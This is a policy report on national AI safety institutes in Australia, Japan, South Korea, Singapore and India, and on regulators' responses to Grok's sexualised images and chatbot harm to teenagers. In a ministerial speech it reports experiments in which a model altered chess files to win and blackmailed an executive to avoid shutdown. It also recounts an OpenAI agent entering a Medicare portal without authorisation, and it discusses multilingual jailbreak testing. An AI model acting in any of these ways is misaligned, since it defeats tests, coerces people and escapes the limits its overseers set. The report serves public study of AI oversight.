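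Some researchers wanted a narrower body. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland told Information Age, a magazine for technology workers, that other parts of government already dealt with current risks and AI adoption, so the institute needed a leader focused on frontier safety. His colleague Alexander Saeri asked for a mission statement centred on frontier risks. Unions, by contrast, welcomed a body that could hold developers to Australian law and community expectations, according to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*.

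### Upstream risks and downstream harms

The mandate that ministers announced on 25 November 2025 was closer to Chaney's proposal than to Noetel's. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, industry minister Tim Ayres and assistant minister for technology Andrew Charlton gave the institute the job of evaluating emerging AI capabilities, advising on changes to the law and coordinating the government's response to harms. They also promised that it would be able to ensure that companies complied with Australian law and with legal standards of fairness and transparency.

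Earlier British ministers had treated bias as a subject for evaluation and research, but their successors had dropped it by then. Australian ministers instead tied fairness to existing law and expected their institute to help the regulators who enforce it.

Ayres and Charlton presented the institute as building on the government's work to restrict deepfake pornography, undetectable stalking tools, and "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. This made the institute part of the same political programme as the action against those apps, but did not give it the task of finding or testing them.

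The National AI Plan of December 2025 set out the two tasks more precisely. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines "upstream" risks as model capabilities, and ways of building and training models, that can create or amplify harm. "Downstream" harms are the effects people may experience when someone uses an AI system. For example, a model's ability to write convincing scam messages is an upstream risk, and the money a pensioner loses to such a scam is a downstream harm.

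The institute produces its own technical findings on upstream risks, but on downstream harms it collects and shares information while regulators and departments decide what to do. The plan also softened the November promise about compliance. The institute would now give independent advice to the regulators who ensure compliance.

The institute's "upstream" work does not necessarily cover catastrophic risks. Neither the announcement nor the plan listed loss of control or biological weapons among its tasks, though their wording is general enough to include both. The plan left possible artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work, to the national security agencies. The Department of Home Affairs coordinates a group on AI and synthetic biology.

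### Why enforcement stayed with existing regulators

The government chose not to make the institute a regulator mainly because AI will be used in every sector, and each sector already has a regulator that knows it. In its April response to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) compared AI to electricity as a general-purpose technology. The medicines regulator can judge a diagnostic tool, and the financial regulators can judge a bank's use of AI. Most of the laws they enforce apply whatever technology a company uses. A Treasury review had found that consumers have the same strong protections for AI products as for other goods.

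Ministers also argued that this arrangement would be quicker than setting up a new authority. In a July 2026 speech in Sydney, *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton promised "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors".

Henry Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, replied the same month that the government had contradicted its own findings. After two and a half years of consultation on the guardrails, the government had concluded that existing laws were inadequate for AI. It then declared them adaptable enough without explaining what had changed.

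The arrangement is also better suited to everyday harms than to frontier risks. A person treated unfairly by a lender's algorithm can go to a regulator, but Australia had no regulator for a model that deceives its developers or escapes a test environment. If the institute found such a model, it could only report it to ministers and to agencies with other jobs.

### What the institute works on

Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, became the institute's first general manager in May 2026, according to Australia's ABC News (2026). The department gave Conroy's title as general manager for AI governance and said the team was still setting up the institute. By July, Charlton described it as up and running, with staff who had worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind. Professor Paul Salmon was about to join as head of safety science research.

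Australia's AI Safety Institute aims to analyse and test new models and applications, support regulators and agencies, and shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. It has its own specialists and works with the Australian Signals Directorate (the electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency) and CSIRO (the national science agency). The table compares the institute's founding tasks with the work that it and ministers have described.

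| Founding task | Known work by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assess advanced models | Tests of frontier models with technical partners; agreements with frontier AI companies |
| Carry out and publish safety research | Projects on alignment and on groups of AI agents |
| Work with other countries | Agreements with the UK and Canadian institutes; joint tests through the international network |
| Help regulators respond to harms | Monitoring of AI's effects on families, communities and businesses; no named project |
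| Support legal compliance, fairness and transparency | No named project |

The alignment project, which CSIRO leads with support from the institute and British partners, studies how people can oversee and check highly capable AI systems on a large scale. Charlton expected results before the end of 2026.

The other project, with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examines what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared them to drivers who all obey the rules and still end up in a traffic jam. A false or malicious instruction given to one agent may also spread to others, and no single company could see the whole chain. Such a failure could disrupt essential services or do less serious harm, such as charging thousands of customers twice, so the project falls partly under each of the institute's tasks.

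Some of the joint tests also cover both frontier risks and everyday harms. Australian researchers have helped test how models work in different languages and whether AI agents leak data, assist fraud or create cyber threats. Fraud and leaked data are everyday harms, even when the tests are on frontier models.

Charlton claimed that the institute had begun testing frontier models within its first month, but did not name the models or say whether it tested them before release, as is done in London, or when they were already on sale.

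### Charlton's frontier and Conroy's two tasks

Charlton's speech divided AI safety into "two horizons". The near one covers chatbots that are unsafe for children, harmful surveillance of workers, and automated decisions about welfare payments. The far one covers autonomous systems, biological risks, mass persuasion and, "above all", misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

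Most of the examples were about misalignment. In one experiment, a leading model that was losing to a chess engine altered the files recording the positions of the pieces, so that its opponent resigned. In another, a model managed a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. Charlton stressed that researchers had engineered this simulation and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. He thought the result showed why testing should come early.

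He wanted policy to keep both horizons in view "without letting either one crowd out the other", but introduced the institute as the body the government had built to understand the frontier. When he and Ayres announced it eight months earlier, they had mentioned fairness, stalking tools and nudify apps. The emphasis had clearly changed, though some of the change may be due to his audience, a conference of AI safety researchers.

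At the same forum, Conroy described a more even plan. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, reports that Conroy intended to work on both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially harms to the most marginalised and vulnerable Australians. The two positions are compatible in principle, but Charlton also said that the two horizons need different "instincts and institutional capability", which is a reason to put them in different organisations.

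The government did much the same a few days later. On 20 July six ministers set out five priorities in a joint release, *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Rowland, Wells and colleagues). The communications minister would lead on a digital duty of care, which would make companies responsible for designing out foreseeable harm. The attorney-general took privacy and automated decisions by federal agencies. Two other ministers took workplace safety and consumer protection. The ministers mentioned the institute separately, for its frontier tests, alignment research and the project on AI agents.

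This division of labour is better evidence than Charlton's choice of examples, because it comes from a list of consumer priorities, none of which the institute led. Other bodies were also handling everyday harms before the institute opened. Australia has had an eSafety Commissioner since 2015, who can act against online abuse and who dealt with the sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. Ministers under pressure over a nudify app could turn to the commissioner instead of the institute, an option the Canadian AI minister lacked after Tumbler Ridge.

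### What A$7 million a year can cover

In July 2026 Weatherall put the institute's budget at A$29.4 million over four years, and Fraser put it at A$29.9 million. Both figures average about A$7.4 million a year. At A$1.95 to the pound, the UK institute's £66 million is about 17 times as much. Weatherall puts the budget of Singapore's institute at around A$11 million a year, so the Australian institute's budget is small even compared with those of other modestly sized institutes.

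The institute has not published a headcount, but its budget gives a rough upper limit. IFP puts the cost of each technical employee at the US centre at about US$350,000 a year, or A$525,000 at A$1.50 to the US dollar. If the Australian budget were spent entirely on staff, it would pay for 14 people at that rate, or about 30 at an average of A$250,000. Setting aside a quarter of the budget for computing, travel and research contracts would reduce the range to between 10 and 22.

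Suppose the institute has 20 staff. Three might run the office, three handle international work and five advise regulators, which leaves nine to test models and do research. Nine good specialists could contribute to joint exercises and examine a few models a year for one or two kinds of risk. They could not maintain separate teams for hacking, biology, loss of control, fraud and companion chatbots. The five advisers would have less than one person for each of the regulators they have to serve, which cover medicines, banking, financial markets, consumer law, privacy and online safety.

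Partners make up for some of this. CSIRO leads the alignment work, and the Signals Directorate has cyber specialists whom the institute could not afford. But a small team is easier to disrupt. If a minister had three of the nine specialists spend six months investigating a chatbot scandal, a third of the testing and research would stop.

Fraser considers the budget too small for everything the government expects of the institute. He also wants the institute to have a clearer remit, more independence and stronger powers to hold AI companies to account. Money alone would not clarify the remit, because the government has kept adding organisations around the institute. On 15 July it set up the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, whose job is to design and legislate a national AI standard, including energy and water rules for large data centres. Fraser found the office's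 relationship with the safety institute unclear. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) notes that Parliament added a joint select committee on AI on 20 August.

### A regulator after all

The policy of relying on existing regulators lasted less than a year for frontier AI. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for Medicare statistics, and the company did not tell the government until September. In response, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a dedicated AI safety regulator on 10 November.

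*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story published by the American network ABC News, lists duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to keep their models secure during development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents, including "misaligned behavior". White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that they would also have to accept third-party evaluation.

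*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the institute would carry out the independent safety assessments and the regulator could penalise companies that refused them. British and Canadian evaluators lack this backing. If OpenAI kept the Australian institute negotiating over access for months, as it did with Canada's, it would risk a fine. The institute itself would have no enforcement powers.

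The plan needs legislation and people to carry it out. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the assessors would come from and how anyone would know they were competent. An institute of about 20 people could not thoroughly assess every new model from every large developer, so it would have to grow, rely on outside testers or neglect its other tasks.

### Measuring drift from a broad start

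The Australian founding texts list two tasks without specifying how much of the institute's work each should take up. If 12 specialists worked on frontier risk this year and eight of them had moved to deepfakes and scams by 2028, two-thirds of the frontier work would be gone. The institute would still be doing what the National AI Plan describes, so comparing its work with its official mandate would not reveal the change.

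The first work programme can serve instead as the baseline for comparing later years, although an institute's first projects may reflect which partners were ready to start rather than what ministers wanted in the long run. Another check is whether either task has been left with no staff or results. An institute can spend four-fifths of its effort on frontier models and still carry out a broad mandate if the rest goes to helping regulators, but if it gives them no help, it has dropped one of its two tasks.

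On this second check, the everyday side looks weak, though not necessarily abandoned. Advice to regulators is rarely made public. If the institute helped the consumer regulator test a misleading shopping app, the regulator would probably announce the case under its own name. A count of regulators' requests and the staff days spent on them would settle the question without revealing anything confidential.

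The institute's first named projects already dealt with frontier risks, but ministers' descriptions of its work shifted toward the frontier between the announcement of November 2025 and Charlton's speech in July. The Medicare breach then pushed the planned work further in that direction. Arguments about deepfakes and chatbots had helped shape the institute's wording, but the first incident to bring it a major new duty involved an AI agent gaining access it should not have had.

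A minister could still reverse this without amending the plan, by asking for a study of nudify apps and citing the passage on downstream harms. The November proposals would make that harder if Parliament turned frontier assessments into a legal duty, because the institute would have to finish those first.

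## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India: institutes with broad remits

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and India set up their institutes between February 2024 and January 2025. All four chose broad remits from the start, as Australia did later, so most of the institutes' work on bias, privacy and deepfakes is not mandate drift. The biggest change among the four has been in Japan, where the government has been pushing its institute toward frontier models and cybersecurity since December 2025.

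India's national AI programme funds a study of gender bias in language models for agriculture, which fits the purpose Indian ministers gave their institute in 2025. The same study at the UK institute would go against a decision British ministers made that year.

| Country | Host | Start | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Innovation Platform Agency | February 2024 | About 30 in March 2026 | ¥8.8 billion in extra funds for 2025 |
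| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | – | About A$11 million a year |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 | 8 at opening, about 30 planned | – |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, with partner institutions | January 2025 | – | – |

### Why they chose breadth

Most of the models people use in these countries come from abroad. Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models have been developed in the United States* notes that Japan relies almost entirely on foreign products for the advanced AI in its cyber defences. The government will call for less reliance on other countries' AI in its revised national security documents, according to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), a Jiji Press report. For now, Japanese officials have little say in how developers train the leading models, but they can help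 local hospitals, banks and ministries check the AI they buy.

Language is another reason, because developers test mostly in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Telugu. When it announced India's institute, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser promised research based on Indian datasets and suited to the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity. Scale AI, an American company that sells data and evaluations, also argues that testing is weakest for languages and legal systems that are scarce in training data. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the international network's tests support the general point.

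Governments also wanted to help industry. The South Korean institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised that it would not hinder AI companies expanding overseas, as Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reports. South Korea has sizeable AI developers, such as Naver and LG, so dependence on imports explains its choice less well than Japan's. A broad remit in these countries therefore often includes industrial competition as well as everyday harms.

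### Japan's guidebooks

The Japanese institute is part of a public technology agency under the industry ministry. Twelve ministries and agencies, including the police and the agriculture ministry, take part in it, along with five public research and technology bodies. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) says it sets its scope "flexibly", in line with global trends. Its director, Akiko Murakami, also has a senior job at the insurance group Sompo.

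The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety partly as making AI safe and fair enough to reduce risks to society, including physical, psychological and economic ones. The definition also calls for AI's makers and users to protect personal data, guard systems against attack, and provide enough information for others to check them.

Fairness and privacy are therefore part of the definition. Misuse is covered less directly. The security part is about attacks on AI systems, much like the narrow meaning British ministers gave the word in 2023, so using AI to attack a power station would come only under the general heading of risks to society.

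The institute turned this definition into advice for companies. Its two main guides cover what to evaluate and how to red-team a system. In March 2025 it added evaluation items for models that handle images and sound, and detailed red-teaming procedures drawn from a trial on a prototype. In September it released free software and datasets that convert the guides into tests, because many firms lacked the expertise to do this themselves. It published a guide to handling AI incidents in January 2026 and, in March, one for companies appointing a chief AI officer.

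The next set of tests is similarly broad. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), an industry ministry plan for strengthening the institute, groups bias, disinformation and data leaks under "safety". It lists jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), security, AI agents and robots as separate categories. A hospital could use one set of questions to test whether a chatbot takes women's symptoms less seriously than men's, and another to test whether it reveals patient records.

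But the institute did few technical evaluations of its own. In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office wrote in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, that the institute had been unable to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. A national laboratory had made datasets that the institute then shared abroad under its own name, and the electronics company NEC was among the contractors that worked on its testing software. The institute had not tested models for back doors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions.

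The Cabinet Office said the institute had produced only guides for companies because it lacked people and money. Japan chose a broad definition of safety, but limited resources also shaped the institute's early work on everyday harms. It had about 30 people, many of them with other jobs, and writing a guide to fairness costs much less than running a biology test.

### Japan's move toward frontier tests

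That began to change in December 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff, the same number as Britain's institute, and to recruit from every ministry and from universities and industry. The same day, the ruling party urged the institute to seek pre-deployment testing work from the world's leading developers and to build up its cybersecurity evaluations. The institute had already signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October.

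Extra money came with the new ambitions. The government set aside ¥380 million for the institute in its 2024 supplementary budget and, a year later, ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it, 23 times as much. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate of ¥200 to the pound, the larger sum is about £44 million, or two-thirds of what the UK institute has each year. But it is a one-off sum that also has to pay for research on robots that work alongside people.

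Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, the institute is to have 60 staff by the end of the 2026 financial year and 100 within three years, half the number Prime Minister Takaichi asked for. The institute says that civil-service pay makes it hard to recruit. It also describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose many partners and layers of governance slow it down.

In early 2026 the government asked ministries to lend the institute 13 officials. The provisional list of their jobs is a rare record of how an institute planned to divide new staff.

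| Planned work | Posts |
|---|---|
| Safety guidelines for sectors such as health care and finance, data quality and certification | 5 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Running the institute | 3 |
| Cooperation with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveying how people use AI, including improper uses | 1 |

More of these posts were for guidelines than for security. The institute was also hiring researchers separately, so the list doesn't show the balance of its whole staff. But it suggests the institute was adding security work while continuing its earlier work for industry.

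The official mandate moved further in July, when Japan's second AI Basic Plan (Cabinet Office, 2026) gave the institute the task of evaluating frontier AI to prevent events that threaten national security. The institute would also collect information on models' hacking abilities and evaluate them. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) links the revision to rapid technical change, including the launch of Anthropic's hacking-capable model Claude Mythos. Mythos probably made cybersecurity more urgent, but it did not start the shift, since the ruling party had asked for similar work the previous December.

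In the same plan, ministers made other bodies responsible for most everyday harms. The Children and Families Agency leads on young people's use of AI, and the communications ministry leads on disinformation. The Cabinet Office is to expand public advice for people harmed by AI, with help from the consumer agency.

The institute still has some work on everyday harms. It is to give technical support when the government investigates AI that may violate people's rights, under Article 16 of Japan's 2025 AI law. Such cases could involve deepfakes, copyright, or discrimination in hiring and education. The Cabinet Office's roadmap also lists chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright together as subjects for future evaluations. Most of the frontier testing has yet to happen, and so far the shift is clearer in official texts and funding than in the work programme.

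### South Korea: an institute written into law

South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It is part of the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* describes the institute's purpose as responding to risks from AI's technical limitations, misuse and loss of control. The founding mandate therefore explicitly covered both catastrophic risk and ordinary failures, such as a system that makes bad decisions because its data is poor.

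The Korea AI Safety Institute opened with eight people on loan from its host laboratory. Kim expected 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. The institute now has sections for policy and international work, for risk classification and evaluation, and for fundamental research. The policy section also responds to AI risks in national security.

The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis that most of its counterparts lack. The law also divides responsibility for AI among several bodies (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*; Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026).

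| Body | What the Act gives it |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (Article 12) | Research on safety risks, and cooperation on safety |
| AI Policy Center (Article 11) | Support for developing AI policy |
| National committee under the president (Article 7) | Oversight of AI policy |
| Science ministry | Setting up or designating the institute and the policy centre |
| Companies with "high-impact" AI (Articles 33–35) | Assessing their own systems, keeping records and reporting risks |

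High-impact AI includes many everyday uses. CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists student assessment among them, along with other uses that greatly affect life, safety or basic rights. If a school's grading system marks poorer children down, the company responsible for the system, not the institute, has the first duty to find the problem. Kim said clearly from the beginning that the institute was not a regulator.

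*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, proposes amending Article 12 so that South Korea's institute can evaluate deployed AI in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish the results. ITIF argues that a system's performance in practice is a better guide to risk than the computing power used to train it. That is sensible, but a staff of about 30 could not regularly check grading software and other high-impact systems and still keep up with frontier models.

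The law makes the institute harder to close by ministerial announcement, but it does less to prevent mandate drift. According to a summary by Tanium, a software company, the institute's legal purpose includes protecting people's lives and physical well-being, which is as open to broad interpretation as the UK institute's mission statement.

### Singapore: testing for other languages and cultures

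In May 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The institute works closely with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's media and telecommunications regulator. Some of the country's best-known AI testing projects belong to IMDA, so they are better evidence of the government's priorities than of the institute's own workload.

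In February 2025 the digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced three projects that reflect this approach. CADE's *Singapore unveils new AI governance initiatives to strengthen global safety standards* lists them as a pilot for testing generative AI applications, a joint test with Japan of how safeguards work in different languages, and a report on a red-teaming challenge about cultural bias. The pilot is also meant to help the market for independent AI testing grow at home and abroad, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

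Even with a translation, a tester in California may think a stereotype about a Southeast Asian ethnic group is harmless because they don't know the history behind it. In the challenge, testers from the region can recognise such stereotypes and find the questions that elicit them. IMDA held the challenge again in January 2026, when Japan's institute invited private security firms to join and learn red-teaming techniques.

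IMDA has also agreed to develop benchmarks with Scale AI. The benchmarks will start with Singapore law and may later help with the laws, languages and cultures of other Southeast Asian countries. A model that gives good legal advice for New York might still give a tenant in Singapore advice that could cost them their deposit. Foreign institutes have little reason to look for this kind of everyday harm.

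### A joint test in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the international network's second joint test, and members presented the first results in Paris in February 2025. The test aimed to improve evaluation methods and see whether results change with the language, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The United States is the only network member missing from the published list of participants.

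Vij, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, gave the full account:

- **Models:** two open-weight models.
- **Languages:** Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.
- **Tasks:** more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks.
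- **Grading:** both another language model, acting as a judge, and human reviewers assessed the answers.

The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The automated judge's reliability also varied, so its scores could not simply replace human review. The researchers recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers, and more thorough checks of the prompts given to automated judges.

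The finding about judges matters because a bad judge can hide the gap that a test is meant to measure. Suppose a model gets the same 500 prompts in English and Telugu, and answers 450 safely in English but only 400 in Telugu. If the automated judge is perfect in English but labels half of the 100 unsafe Telugu answers as safe, it will report 450 safe answers in both languages, even though the model gave twice as many unsafe answers in Telugu.

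The test is useful for both frontier and everyday risks. Privacy violations and non-violent crime already harm ordinary people. Jailbreaks matter for both, since someone who bypasses a model's safeguards in Kiswahili might want a convincing scam message or instructions for a weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) explicitly links multilingual testing to catastrophic risk. The Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, argues that the danger of an answer can depend on local infrastructure, rules and attackers. But it also calls for more research on how cultural blind spots affect weapons and cyber risks. The joint test's crime and privacy prompts cannot settle that question, because a model may have stronger safeguards on biology than on fraud.

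The network's third joint test, described in Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*, moved from chatbots to AI agents. It covered data leaks, fraud and cyber threats, which Australian researchers helped to examine. An agent that handles email in Malay could expose a customer's bank details or enable a larger attack, and testers can look for both problems in the same exercise. This lets small institutes take part in frontier testing with few resources, without giving up work on local harms.

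### India: many partners instead of one laboratory

The Indian government announced its institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme to expand the development and use of AI. The institute's official task is to help protect Indian citizens from "any harm from the use of AI". IndiaAI also lists four duties: research on Indian tools and benchmarks, frameworks for AI governance, training, and preparation for next-generation systems, which is the only one clearly related to frontier AI.

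India uses what it calls a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small centre assigns tasks and partner institutions do most of the technical work. In May 2025 the institute invited universities, companies, start-ups and government bodies to apply, and it later extended the deadline to July. Applicants say what they can contribute, and each one accepted sets up a dedicated "cell" to carry out its assigned work. The institute can change a partner's tasks as needs change.

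This arrangement gives India access to far more expertise than one office could hold. It also makes mandate drift hard to measure, because the institute could move ten cells from privacy to cybersecurity without hiring anyone or changing its official purpose. But the choice of partners limits how far the work can move, since a group of speech researchers cannot suddenly start evaluating bioweapons risks.

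India's government had begun funding AI safety projects before it announced the institute. In December 2024, ministers described eight projects, on themes from bias to auditing, in an answer to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). They opened a second round the same month. According to The Tribune, it drew more than 400 proposals, of which a committee selected five. The table classifies all 13 projects by main subject.

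| Main subject | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and forensic analysis | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bias | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Privacy and removing information from models | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Explaining, auditing and governing AI | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Synthetic data | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Security testing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **5** | **13** |

The deepfake projects include Saakshya, a detection and governance system from the Indian Institutes of Technology in Jodhpur and Madras. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, also lists a real-time detector for fake voices and work with Himachal Pradesh's state forensic service. Digital Futures Lab and Karya are running the study of gender bias in agricultural models. The security project, Anvil, is a tool for attacking language models to find their weaknesses.

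None of the 13 is mainly about biological weapons or loss of control. Two could still help with frontier risk. Anvil might reveal how to get round a powerful model's safeguards, and machine unlearning, which removes information from a trained model, could remove dangerous knowledge as well as private data.

The first round had no projects on deepfakes and the second had three. The government opened the second round before it announced the institute, so the subject belongs to the founding programme, even though the increase could look like a reaction to public concern. Work on deepfakes would be mandate drift only if it later displaced work that ministers had assigned at the start, such as preparing for next-generation AI.

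### After local incidents

South Korea and Singapore have not publicly changed their institutes' mandates in response to a local scandal or attack. In India, legal responsibility for deepfakes lies outside the institute. According to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, the country's IT Rules require social media platforms to act promptly against deepfakes and disinformation or become legally liable. The institute's role on deepfakes is limited to supporting better detection tools.

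Japan has had more reason to change its institute. In a June draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office wrote that possible violations of portrait rights and copyright had drawn public attention over the previous six months, and it mentioned worries about people depending too much on AI. Neither concern became the institute's main new task when ministers adopted the plan in July, although the institute may deal with similar cases when it supports official investigations.

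In October, after a wave of cyberattacks and data leaks, the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced a team of ethical hackers. Japan Today's *Japan to launch team of white-hat hackers to counter waves of cyberattacks* reports that the team will sit inside the Innovation Platform Agency, which also hosts the AI safety institute. The minister chose to create a separate unit instead of giving the institute another job. The hackers could help the institute's staff test models for dangerous abilities, but the two teams may compete for the same recruits while the institute is trying to double in size.

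## Sexualised images from Grok and chatbot harm to teenagers: cases that went to regulators

Two sets of incidents gave ministers an obvious reason to ask their AI safety institutes for help with everyday harms. In one, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed. In the other, parents blamed chatbots for the deaths of their teenage children. Regulators, state attorneys general and legislators handled nearly all the response. Among the institutes, only the European AI Office, which is also a regulator, took on lasting new work.

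### Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026

On X, Musk's social network, a user could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini. Grok then posted the altered picture where others could see it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes users having Grok produce images of children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes being physically hurt.

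Nobody has an exact count of the sexualised images Grok produced. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. Vergnolle's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated from a sample. It counted sexualised pictures of people who looked under 18, so some may not meet the legal definition.

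xAI was badly prepared. Vergnolle cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. X had also filed three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, the law on large online platforms, without assessing Grok in any of them. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

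Governments reacted within weeks, and all of them used existing law.

| Body | First formal step in 2026 | Threat behind it |
|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | 2 January: gave X 72 hours to report on its response | Loss of legal protection for what users post |
| Australia's eSafety Commissioner | Early January: took up complaints and questioned X about safeguards | Removal orders, and fines of up to A$49.5 million |
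| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | 12 January: opened an investigation of X | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| European Commission | 26 January: opened an investigation of X | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February: opened an investigation of X and xAI | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

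India got the quickest visible result. Indian officials said that by 11 January X had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts.

On 15 January, X announced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images. Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but continued its investigation. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other or find through search, so it covered pictures on X but generally not pictures made privately in the separate Grok app. If a picture made privately in the app was pornographic, only the rules on age checks applied. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the app.

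By autumn the case had narrowed. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) records that X had fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography, and that the regulator would concentrate on illegal content from October. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Grok would still sexualise people when users said outright that the subjects had not consented. In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology firms more widely that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

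The European case has been just as slow, and the Commission had reached no decision by 3 December. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out the main question of the case, which is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's functions to the platform. Vergnolle argues that X plainly should have included Grok in its risk reports, and that a failure to enforce the law here would be a bad sign for cases about disinformation or addictive design, where illegality is much harder to establish.

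### Looking for the institutes

The UK institute was allowed to work on Grok and had some of the relevant expertise. Kyle's letter had excluded bias but not child sexual abuse, and the institute already had a criminal misuse team. Yet judging by their titles and one-line summaries, none of its blog posts from January to 26 October 2026 is mainly about Grok or sexualised images. Its one post on AI-generated child abuse material dates from December 2025, before the scandal became public. Ofcom named the Information Commissioner's Office as a partner in a February update, but did not mention the institute there or on its case page.

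None of the US centre's publications up to November 2026 is mainly about sexualised images or mental health either. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI in January.

India's institute is part of a programme run by the IT ministry that wrote to X, so an official could easily have involved it. The ministry had already funded three projects on detecting deepfakes, but detection would have been little use here because Grok was already known to have made the pictures. None of the institute's listed projects is about Grok.

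Australia is a poor test because its institute had no general manager until four months after the scandal. None of the projects ministers described in July addresses image abuse.

An engineer at the UK institute may well have explained image models to Ofcom over the phone, and private help like this might not appear in the institute's publications. But such advice takes a few days and would leave the institute's work programme largely unchanged.

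### Teenagers and chatbots

The best-known American case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a role-play service. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died in California at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' claims, but the agreement does not establish how far its chatbots contributed to the deaths.

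In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. It used a power to gather information for a study, which does not require it to suspect a company of breaking the law.

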